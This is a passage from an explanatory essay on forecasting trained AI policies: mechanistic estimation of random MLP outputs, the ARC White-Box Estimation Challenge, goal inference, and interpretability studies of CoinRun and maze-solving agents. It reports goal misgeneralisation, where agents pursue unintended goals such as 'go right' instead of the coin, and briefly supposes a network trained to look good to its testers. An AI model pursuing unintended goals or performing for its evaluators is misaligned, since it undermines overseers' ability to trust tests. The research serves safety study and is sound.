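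Discarding the higher orders causes little error in a wide network, because a sum of many weakly related quantities is close to Gaussian. If the third neuron had added up 128 independent differences of the same kind instead of one, the Gaussian formula would have been wrong by about 0.04% instead of 17%.

### Random networks of moderate depth

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied the method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. They drew the weights at random, as developers do before training, and estimated each network's average output over Gaussian inputs.

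For a network with n neurons per layer (width n) and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reduce the squared error to about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers error targets of about 1/n² or less and networks with polynomial activation functions, though they expect it to extend to the ReLU. It does not establish how wide a network must be before the algorithm becomes faster than sampling, which depends on the network's depth.

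They therefore tested ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, using averages over about 17 billion sampled inputs as the ground truth. In networks with four hidden layers, cumulant propagation was more accurate than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic to reach the same error. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of about 1,000. With eight, the version that kept fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to a lack of serious effort to optimize the code.

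Earlier attempts had mostly stopped at means and covariances. Extending the method to higher orders required more careful treatment of terms that pair a neuron with itself. In a random network, the covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, so approximating it roughly adds little error, but a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink. When Wu and colleagues removed the two adjustments that account for this, the error stopped falling with width.

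The results on rare events are more relevant to forecasting dangerous behaviour. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a switch that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They gave their algorithm about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sampled runs. Sampling is nearly useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, since the sample will usually contain none, and guessing zero gives a smaller error. The algorithm's error was below 30% of the true value for events a hundred times rarer than that, or about 2 in a million. It was more accurate than every alternative they tried until the events were almost 10,000 times rarer.

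A developer could use such estimates in training. Ordinary training adjusts a network in response to examples, so a disaster absent from the examples has no effect on it. Wu and colleagues instead trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by reducing a calculated estimate of its loss, without sampling any inputs. The network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are only reliable for random weights and its weights stop being random as it learns.

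### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Real networks are often much deeper than four layers. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, invited the public to improve on the method. Contestants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge received the weights of random MLPs and had to estimate their average outputs within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling. ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

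Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget equal to about 65,000 ordinary runs. The best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In the strongest published entries, contestants refined sampling by using the fact that doubling the input of a bias-free ReLU network doubles its output. This let them account for the input's size exactly and sample only its direction. Several used a set of 66,048 directions from coding theory, spread more evenly than random ones. They also skipped neurons that were almost never active, which takes some knowledge of the network's internals.

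How far the analytic methods fell behind depends on the comparison. The contest score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, subject to a minimum share, so lower is better. One contestant's write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, compares the scores of an analytic estimator and the refined sampler that replaced it. Team Puffi submitted both an improved form of cumulant propagation and an entry that relied mainly on sampling (*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*). jamesrahenry (2026) collected these and other results from the contest forum in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*.

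| Analytic method | Sampling method | Measure | Analytic method worse by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means and covariances only | Plain sampling | Squared error | about 40 times |
| Covariance-based estimator | Same team's refined sampler | Contest score | 23 times |
| Team Puffi's cumulant method | Same team's sampling-based entry | Contest score | 18 times |
| Team Puffi's cumulant method | Evenly spread inputs, same 30 networks | Squared error | 7.94 times |

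These are only the published methods, and most of the high-scoring teams published nothing. By the end of Phase 1, the organisers had removed the top two entries from the public leaderboard, whose errors were too low for any published technique to explain.

A sampler runs each input exactly through every layer, so its only error comes from which inputs it happened to draw. Cumulant propagation adds an approximation error at every layer and carries it into the next layer's calculation. According to an analysis by the contestant hyojun_kwon, cited in the original version of the census, errors in the mean neither grow nor die out, because developers scale random weights to keep signals steady from layer to layer. The errors from all 32 layers therefore accumulate. Another contestant, amalgonim, found that almost all of the final error came from the means. Combining exact means with estimated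 variances gave a squared error about 50 times smaller than combining exact variances with estimated means.

Keeping third-order cumulants did not solve the problem. When hyojun_kwon measured the error of ARC's own algorithm, it grew by a factor of 3.1 from 4 to 8 layers, 7.9 from 8 to 16, and 11.8 from 16 to 32. Correcting the error in one layer can also make the overall error larger, because errors from different layers partly cancel.

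Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm keeps. L/n was 4/256 in their successful tests with four hidden layers and 32/256 in Phase 1, which is eight times larger. With K = 3, the conjectured limit on the squared error is therefore 8³ = 512 times higher in Phase 1.

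For Phase 2, the organisers changed the shape to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive, which brought L/n back to 1/64. The best available results are from the public leaderboard in September, about five weeks before the 17 October 2026 deadline. A one-person team, 504aldo, was then about tenth of 139 with a version of cumulant propagation that kept third-order cumulants and approximated part of the fourth order. Its contest score was about 200 times better than that of pure sampling, by the team's own comparison in *Everything we tried*.

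ARC's original algorithm would have taken 3.7 times the permitted budget on these networks. 504aldo, who directed a language model that wrote all the code, reduced a similar calculation to a quarter of the budget, mostly by finding more efficient ways to store and combine the third-order cumulants. ARC's starter method, which kept only means and covariances, had a squared error of about 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, while 504aldo's version reached 2.1 × 10⁻⁸. A few of that version's constants were fitted to eight public networks, so its estimates don't come from the weights alone. The leaders were more accurate and used only about 15% of the budget, but they had not revealed their methods.

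The reversal between the two phases is good evidence that a network's depth relative to its width determines which approach is better, at least when the weights are random. The contest did not include trained networks.

### Trained networks with ten to 432 parameters

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants matter most, so the algorithm can discard the rest. This assumption fails for trained networks, because training can make a few particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm has no way to identify them. ARC hopes that the explanation, updated after every training step, could be used to identify them.

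*Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) gives exact formulas for the mean and variance of a trained ReLU network's output when its inputs are Gaussian, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

In January 2026 ARC released a collection of tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, to show how hard the general problem is. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three of them in detail. All three take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

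The smallest network has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so its task is to pick the smaller. Its choice depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative. The weights determine a₀ and a₁, which are always positive but differ between wedges of the input plane. Away from the line x₀ = x₁, their values always give the right answer. Near that line, a perfect network would have a₀ = a₁, and in the trained network the two are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer along a line tilted very slightly from the correct one, and it is wrong in the two thin slivers between the lines. Together, the slivers span about 1/2,048 of the 2π radians in a full turn, so the predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Matching this estimate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of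 runs.

From the analysis, ARC also learned how to build a better network by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. Its two internal units end up holding x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, with negative values replaced by zero, so it always chooses correctly.

ARC uses this network to illustrate surprise accounting, a way of measuring whether an explanation is complete. The method adds up, in bits, how surprising each fact in the explanation is, then adds any surprise that remains about the network's performance. Learning whether a weight is positive or negative counts as one bit, like learning the result of a coin toss. The explanation of the 10-parameter network uses ten signs and four checks on whether a weight is larger than 1, which makes 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four outer wedges adds 4 bits. Finding them equal to within 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹) in each of the two wedges around the line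 adds 22. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over.

ARC counts a network as fully understood when this total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. Forty bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to bring a₀ and a₁ that close together. The measure penalises explanations that merely check every case. In a deep network the number of wedges grows exponentially with depth, so checking each one would soon use more bits than the weights contain.

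The second network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to reduce the number of cases, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands the network.

The third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 internal units approximately do. One approximately holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others track the largest with a different number excluded. This strategy is sensible because excluding a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. A 22-unit network that ARC built by hand on the same principle was right 99% of the time. But ARC could not disentangle the denser connections of most of the trained network's remaining 11 units, and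 the small errors in its description of the five add up. ARC could not use what it knew to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy that was competitive with sampling.

ARC posed that as an open challenge, and said that meeting it for most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major research breakthrough. Nobody appears to have published a solution. A person who knew only ARC's partial account could predict quite well the values of some units on a new list of numbers, but couldn't work out why the network fails on 4.7% of lists rather than 1% or 10%.

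### From an average to a forecast

A good estimate of an average can be a forecast about novel inputs, provided that someone can specify those inputs. For example, one could estimate how often the pole network would drop the pole from starting angles between 8° and 12°, a range that was absent from its training. A mechanistic estimate would not rely on the assumption that the network behaves there as it did near upright. This kind of coarse prediction matters for safety, and making it doesn't require imagining the particular state in which the network fails.

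The estimate would not reveal what the network does at 9° with the pole swinging back at 20° per second. The matching sampling principle does not guarantee an accurate answer for that case either. It limits the average error over random contexts, so an estimator could satisfy it and still be badly wrong about one unusual context. If the context fixed the entire input, nothing would be left to average over, and the estimator could use its permitted time to run the network. The estimates of Wu and colleagues are likewise accurate on average over random networks but, unlike a compact proof, give no guarantee about any particular one.

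Most interesting situations are also harder to specify than a range of angles. Cumulant propagation starts from a formula for the inputs, and nobody has a formula for everything that people might type into a chatbot. Winer accepts that some facts about the world, such as how often users ask for homework help, can only come from data. He would learn the distribution of inputs from samples and use deduction only for the network, because the network, unlike the world, may have been trained to look good to its testers. ARC has done little work on this so far. Even if ARC succeeds, a distribution learned from today's inputs won't include kinds of situation that haven't arisen yet, so someone would have to describe those separately.

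Rollouts add a further difficulty because a policy applies the same weights at every step, as a recurrent network does. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, since reusing the weights makes structure far more likely to arise by chance. For a policy that acts for hundreds of steps, an estimator would also have to track how the environment responds.

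## Predicting from a policy's goal instead of its mechanism

If a policy steers towards the same result whatever happens on the way, we can predict that result without tracking the policy through hundreds of steps. Beth's objection to Park relied on this, since people predict each other from goals and habits without knowing anything about each other's neurons. For AI, this suggests that the most useful thing to know about a policy is its goal, and that its mechanism matters mainly as evidence of that goal.

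### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, an opponent applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state and traces the effects of each input. This would work in principle but take far too much work, so people mostly use it to predict failures, such as an unplugged computer not responding. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the machine has certain information and goals, works out the best move given both, and expects the machine to make it.

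A mechanistic description of a network belongs to the design stance, except that researchers have to discover the design because nobody wrote it. Dennett thought the best chess programs of his day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope was the intentional stance. He didn't think it mattered whether the computer really had beliefs and desires, because the predictions would be the same.

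Dennett called such predictions precarious. The forecaster may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, several moves may be equally good, or the forecaster may not play well enough to find the best one. A flaw in the program can also produce a move that a forecaster who assumes good play would not predict. Dennett therefore recommended the intentional stance when there is reason to think a system is well designed. Natural selection gives such a reason for animals, even those on a distant planet, because it favours creatures that respond appropriately to the more common events around them. Training gives a similar reason for policies, but it selects for good responses only to the kinds of situation it includes.

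### Foreseeing the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) avoids some of these difficulties by predicting the result of a chess game instead of its moves. Suppose Garry Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster. A poor player trying to guess the next move can only pick the best move they can find, so they would make the same guess for either man. But their belief that Kasparov is stronger is still testable, because it implies that the game is more likely to end in a position where he has won.

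Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, even without knowing where the drive starts. To predict this, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

One commenter objected that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine, although nobody can calculate its bounces and gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that the chances of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, whereas someone with a table of Kasparov's likely moves couldn't predict the winner without knowing that he was trying to win. A third saw nothing mysterious here, since a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps a room near 20 degrees, although nobody can say when it will switch the heating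 on without knowing the weather. The result stays the same because the actions change to suit the circumstances.

Erik Jenner applied the same idea to an AI, AlphaZero, in the first reply to Park under *The limited upside of interpretability*. AlphaZero chooses moves by tree search, exploring possible continuations and favouring those that lead to positions its network rates highly. Knowing this is enough to expect it to win. Jenner then imagined a chess program that was a single large network and had learned to search by itself. If interpretability researchers found that it was doing something like tree search and gave very high values to clearly winning positions, they could make an educated guess that it was a good player without running it.

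The researchers in this example only have to recognise the search and identify its goal, without tracing any particular decision. Beren suggested that this would be easier in a system built from separate parts, because researchers could study the planner and the value function and ignore how the system represents, say, chairs. Park doubted that an AI built this way could reach human-level abilities.

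"It will win" is also a stronger claim than "it is a good player". Whether the program wins depends on how far ahead it searches, how accurate its value estimates are and who the opponent is, so the forecaster needs to know the program's goal and have some measure of its strength.

The general argument has three premises:

1. The policy has a stable goal, which it keeps in the new situation.
2. The forecaster can identify that goal.
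3. The policy is competent enough in the new situation to reach it.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer a policy's goal from its behaviour. They look for a reward function, a score for each situation or action, that the behaviour maximises. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions usually fits. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy then scores the same. They proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, but this is a rule of thumb.

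Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption and divided a policy into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into actions. They proved that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Someone who keeps winning at chess may want to win and choose good moves, but the same games fit a player who wants to lose and always chooses the worst moves for losing, or one who wants nothing and moves out of habit.

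Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the strange explanations are no more complicated than the sensible one, so simplicity can't rule them out. Putting a minus sign on both the reward and the planner is enough to turn the sensible explanation into the one where the player wants to lose. The explanation where the player wants nothing is simpler still, since it is little more than the policy itself. Watching more games doesn't help either, because all three explanations fit every game.

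This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help the player, but a smaller one for a forecaster. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so their rival explanations, like the two XOR formulas, always predict the same behaviour. A forecaster has trouble when goals that predict the same behaviour on familiar inputs predict different behaviour on novel ones.

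More varied observations can help with that. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied policies that usually choose better actions but sometimes try others, so how often they choose an action indicates how much they value it. They showed that an observer can recover such a policy's reward function from its behaviour in sufficiently different environments. The forecaster then has to find environments that differ in the right way.

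### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. Only the coin earned a reward, but on these levels an agent that tried to go right would have behaved the same way as one that tried to reach the coin.

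When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a policy that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

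A forecaster who inferred these agents' goal from the reward function would have been wrong, but could at least have known where to be unsure by asking which other goals fitted the training levels. Armstrong and colleagues partly automated this step. Their proprietary algorithm used images from 50 new levels, with no reward information. It compared them with what the agent had seen in training and proposed two candidate goals, which matched "get the coin" and "go right". A person then chose between them, and after further training the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

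A forecaster who knows that the training data separated two goals, even occasionally, also has some reason to expect the policy to pursue the intended one. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and it learned to collect coins anywhere.

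The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end, rather than just going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that agents could pass through. All 114 times an agent reached it, the agent kept going right.

The result complicates attempts to read a goal from a network's internals. These agents also had a critic, a component that learned to estimate future reward. It gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Someone who took these values to be the agent's goal would have predicted that it would stop at the wall. AlphaZero uses its value estimates to guide the search for each move, whereas these agents use the critic only during training, not to choose actions afterwards. Researchers therefore need to check that the values they have found control behaviour before using Jenner's approach.

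### Mixed goals and missing competence

Some policies may not have a single goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests, where each chest took one key to open and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the corner of the screen. The researchers summarised its behaviour as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which is hardly a single goal.

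Langosco and colleagues also proposed a test of whether a policy is pursuing a goal at all. It compares two explanations of the policy's path, that it is heading for a particular place or that it is following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. On a 20 × 20 grid, the test gave paths that led efficiently to the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route got a probability of about 0.07. However, these paths were generated from simple rules, not by trained networks, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. The test also requires the path that the policy took in the new situation, so it is more useful for diagnosing a failed forecast than for predicting behaviour in advance.

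Predictions based on a policy's goal also fail when the policy can't reach that goal. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which their trained agent stayed at the left, near some monsters. Even a forecaster who knew that the agent tended to go right would have been wrong about where it finished. A policy that is very skilled on familiar inputs can also fail to reach its goal on unfamiliar ones. For example, researchers have found odd strategies that beat superhuman Go programs.

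### Predicting preferences from training history

Langosco and colleagues discovered their agents' goals by running the agents in altered levels. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history, without examining its network.

Brown and Young trained 298 agents to move around small mazes, which the agents saw as images, and find an object with a particular colour and shape. There were three colours and four shapes, so 12 possible goals. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million. Some mazes contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

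They then tested every agent in mazes containing two objects. There were 24 possible objects, which made 276 pairs, and some had a colour or shape that had never been part of a training goal (one such colour and two such shapes). They ran each agent 100 times on each pair, about 8 million runs in total, and counted how often it reached one object first, the other first, or neither within 200 steps.

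The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young scored the objects using the system that ranks chess players, fitting the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. On the remaining quarter, excluding near ties, the scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often with 89.73% accuracy. This supports the premise that the policy has something like a stable goal, at least for these agents in these mazes.

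The preferences also depended on earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If both goals were red, the agent developed a stronger preference for red and a much weaker one for the second goal's shape than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, simulates how these preferences form. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of each agent's network with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. The value of an object is

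v = φ · Sw,

where φ marks which colour and shape the object has, and S is a table that records how strongly agents learn each feature and how learning one affects the others. If two objects have values v₁ and v₂, the predicted chance that the agent reaches the first is

e^v₁ / (e^v₁ + e^v₂ + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. To simulate a stage of training without distractors, the method adjusts w in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach its training goal, and the adjustments shrink to nothing as the goal's value approaches a fixed level. The next stage starts from the numbers that the last one left.

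Suppose agents learn every feature equally easily, all values start at 0 and the fixed level is 2. Training on a red cross raises both red and cross to 1. If the next goal is a red diamond, its value is already 1 because it is red. Training adds the missing 1, split equally, so red rises to 1.5 and diamond to 0.5, while cross stays at 1. If the agent had trained only on the red diamond, diamond would have reached 1. After training on both goals, a red cross has a value of 2.5 and a red diamond 2, so the model predicts that an agent offered both will reach its old goal 59% of the time, its latest goal 36% of the time and neither 5% of the time.

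In the real data, some features were easier to learn than others. Shapes usually mattered more than colours. The cross had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Brown and Young estimated these differences from the agents' behaviour, using 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents.

They measured accuracy by the mismatch between predicted and observed frequencies, where 0 is perfect. To test the method on unfamiliar training histories, they left some agents out when they fitted the constants:

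| Method | Held-out training histories | Fitted to one-stage training, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The second column is the most impressive because the method's mismatch was less than half that of guessing, on a kind of training not used in the fit. A model that simply adds the values of colour and shape could not get below a mismatch of about 0.125, even with direct access to each agent's choices. On held-out histories, latent policy gradients therefore closed almost 90% of the gap between guessing and that limit. Ignoring the order of the stages increased the mismatch surprisingly little, although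 order clearly mattered when two goals shared a feature, so the method may not capture this effect well.

When Brown and Young fitted the method to all the data, it identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, against 77.28% for the version that used only the last stage. The figure was 79.03% when they excluded attempts that reached neither object. These percentages measure the model's fit to data it had already used, so they are weaker evidence of forecasting ability than the table. The model's probabilities were also off by about 20 percentage points on average.

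The forecasts also required many runs of other agents. The agents being tested had not seen the test mazes, but the method had learned its constants from how other agents behaved with the same 276 pairs. It can save a developer from testing the next agent in a family, but someone with a single agent and no related agents to study could not use it this way. Brown and Young also used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with no more than two training stages and a single random start for each agent.

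The constants may not carry over to other settings. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour influenced it more than shape, whereas shape usually had more influence in Brown and Young's mazes. A model whose only features are colours and shapes also could not have predicted the CoinRun result, because "go right" is not a property of the coin. Someone has to think of the relevant features first, which is much harder when predicting a language model's behaviour than when predicting an agent's choice between coloured shapes in a maze.

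### Outcomes and routes

Knowing a policy's goal mostly helps predict where it will end up, and helps much less in predicting how it will get there. Yudkowsky's passenger doesn't mind which streets the friend takes, but would mind if the friend drove through red lights to save time. Langosco and colleagues likewise note that a system could pursue the right objective by undesirable means. Predicting such means requires knowing what else the policy values or avoids, or something about how it chooses its actions.

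Forecasts from goals are least reliable when a policy is a bundle of habits that happened to produce the right result in training. They can also be hard to refute. Dennett observed that when someone acts unexpectedly, observers first revise their view of what that person knows or wants, and only later question whether the person is rational. A forecaster who does this with a policy can find a goal to fit almost any behaviour after the event. The CoinRun researchers guarded against this by using a permeable wall, so that "go right" and "go to the wall" required different actions and one of the two goals had to fail the test. If every goal the forecaster proposes fails such tests, Dennett advises giving up the intentional stance and looking for regular patterns of response instead, which is a kind of design stance.

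## Forecasts about agents trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, and training adjusts its weights to favour the ones that earn more reward. Researchers have looked inside several of these agents and then checked whether they behaved as expected. Most of the agents play simple games, so forecasts about them are easy to check. But researchers seldom wrote down their forecasts before testing them, so readers need to know when they made each one and what they had already run.

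### A mouse in a maze

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agents, also trained networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of these networks, with 3.5 million weights, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The mouse always started at the bottom left. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues wanted to know what the mouse would do if they put the cheese elsewhere.

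In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, team member Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout) invited readers to forecast the team's first results days before it published them. (Shard theory holds that a trained agent has several goals, each active in situations like those where training rewarded it.) Readers knew the network's architecture and how Langosco and colleagues had trained it, but had not seen its weights or activations, so their forecasts tested how much one can predict from a policy's training without knowing its mechanism. The team had already run the network, but most readers had not seen the results. One reader had discussed them with the team and warned that this might have influenced his answers.

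Most readers expected the mouse to head for the top-right corner and turn aside for cheese that was close enough. This was broadly right. In 5,239 mazes where the route to the cheese forks off from the route to the corner, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was near the top-right corner, as one reader had predicted with 90% confidence. Another reader expected the straight-line distance to the cheese to matter rather than the number of steps along the path, but the number of steps clearly mattered, and the evidence for straight-line distance was weaker.

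Readers also estimated the chance that the network had a single goal. Three of the four who gave a figure put it at 10% or less, and the fourth at 80%. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* that it had several goals, active in different circumstances. They had originally expected two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and had dismissed mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. They had to correct this account because two goals were not enough to describe the network's behaviour in mazes where the mouse went to neither place.

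Readers disagreed most about whether editing the network's activations could redirect the mouse. The edits had to work for a range of destinations in at least 75% of mazes. One reader gave a 75% chance that this was impossible, while another gave a 40% chance that changing 0.01% of the activations would be enough. The team found that an even smaller edit, changing one activation out of 32,768 (0.003%), often redirected the mouse, but not to every destination. For the largest mazes, a team member guessed that editing about 11 activations would work half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right. Nobody can give the readers an overall score because the team did not have answers to all of its own questions.

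The evidence for one of the team's own forecasts weakened on further analysis. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese affected the mouse's choice even after accounting for the number of steps. An agent that values a reward less the longer it takes to reach should respond only to the number of steps, but under shard theory, cheese might attract the mouse more when it looked close. Turner and colleagues initially reported the effect as a correct prediction. Grietzer and Turner (2023) then analysed a second batch of 10,000 runs in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* and found that leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce predictive accuracy. They called the evidence for the effect weak, and Turner said he would no longer make it a headline result.

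The team also predicted the mouse's choice statistically from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. On mazes held back from the fit, these predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". That removed a little over a third of the errors, but the method required thousands of runs on mazes of the same unfamiliar kind and used no knowledge of the network's internals.

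### Testing the cheese channels

Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid whose cells roughly correspond to places in the maze. By moving the cheese around, the team found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with it. They hypothesised that these channels affect the mouse's actions mainly by carrying the position of the cheese.

This implies that replacing the activations in these channels with those from another maze should make no difference if the cheese is in the same place in both, however different the walls are. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should act as though the cheese were there. Mini and colleagues tried this in 200 mazes and checked whether the mouse's most likely action at the fork changed. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when the cheese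 was in the same place. The hypothesis was right about which replacement would matter more, but the channels must also carry something else, because replacements with the cheese in the same place sometimes changed the action too.

A different edit led to a clearer forecast. The team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and recorded the difference in activations, which they called the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector at every later step in that maze, the mouse usually ignored the cheese. Adding it had little effect, and a vector from one maze usually failed in another. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one particular location. This would explain why adding it had little effect, since the network could already detect the cheese. It also implied that the vector should work in a different maze if the cheese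 was in the same place. The team had not yet tried this, and when they did, the vector worked. Grietzer's explanation also implies that the edited network should behave exactly as it would with no cheese in the maze, which was true in some mazes but not in others.

Turner also guessed that he could steer the mouse by moving the positive activations in channel 55, although he forgot to write the forecast down before trying it. Mini and colleagues set one activation in this channel to a large positive value and measured how likely the mouse was to take each step of the direct path to a chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the probability averaged about 0.65 per step. It rose to about 0.70 when they edited all 11 channels, and higher still when they placed real cheese on the square. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking cheese, and a forecaster who relied on the 11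 channels would have underestimated how strongly real cheese attracts the mouse.

The team still had to run the policy on novel inputs. They found the channels by putting cheese in places where it had never been during training, and they had to run each edited network to see what it did. One commenter on the team's post argued that channel 55 may hold the network's belief about where the cheese is, rather than its desire for cheese. He said that changing a belief might not reliably change behaviour in a more capable agent with complicated plans. Turner agreed that this kind of editing was unlikely to be a practical way to control such an agent.

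Later work partly explained why the mouse goes to the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* found that many channels in the last convolutional layer of the same network mean "go up", "go right" and so on. Following these directions led to the cheese when it was in its usual region, but often to the top right when it was elsewhere. Other agents may not have such specialised channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied an agent that collects several objects and found no channels devoted to particular targets. Instead, strongly negative activations marked regions of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected the objects.

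### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In an earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made a more precise edit and measured the side effects. They trained a network on the original version of CoinRun, where the hazards include moving enemies and stationary buzzsaws. The network had no memory and chose each action from a single image.

They recorded the network's activations on a few thousand ordinary images from the game. They then calculated how much each activation in the third of five convolutional layers raised or lowered the network's estimate of its chance of success, and grouped activations with similar effects. Many groups matched recognisable objects, including coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

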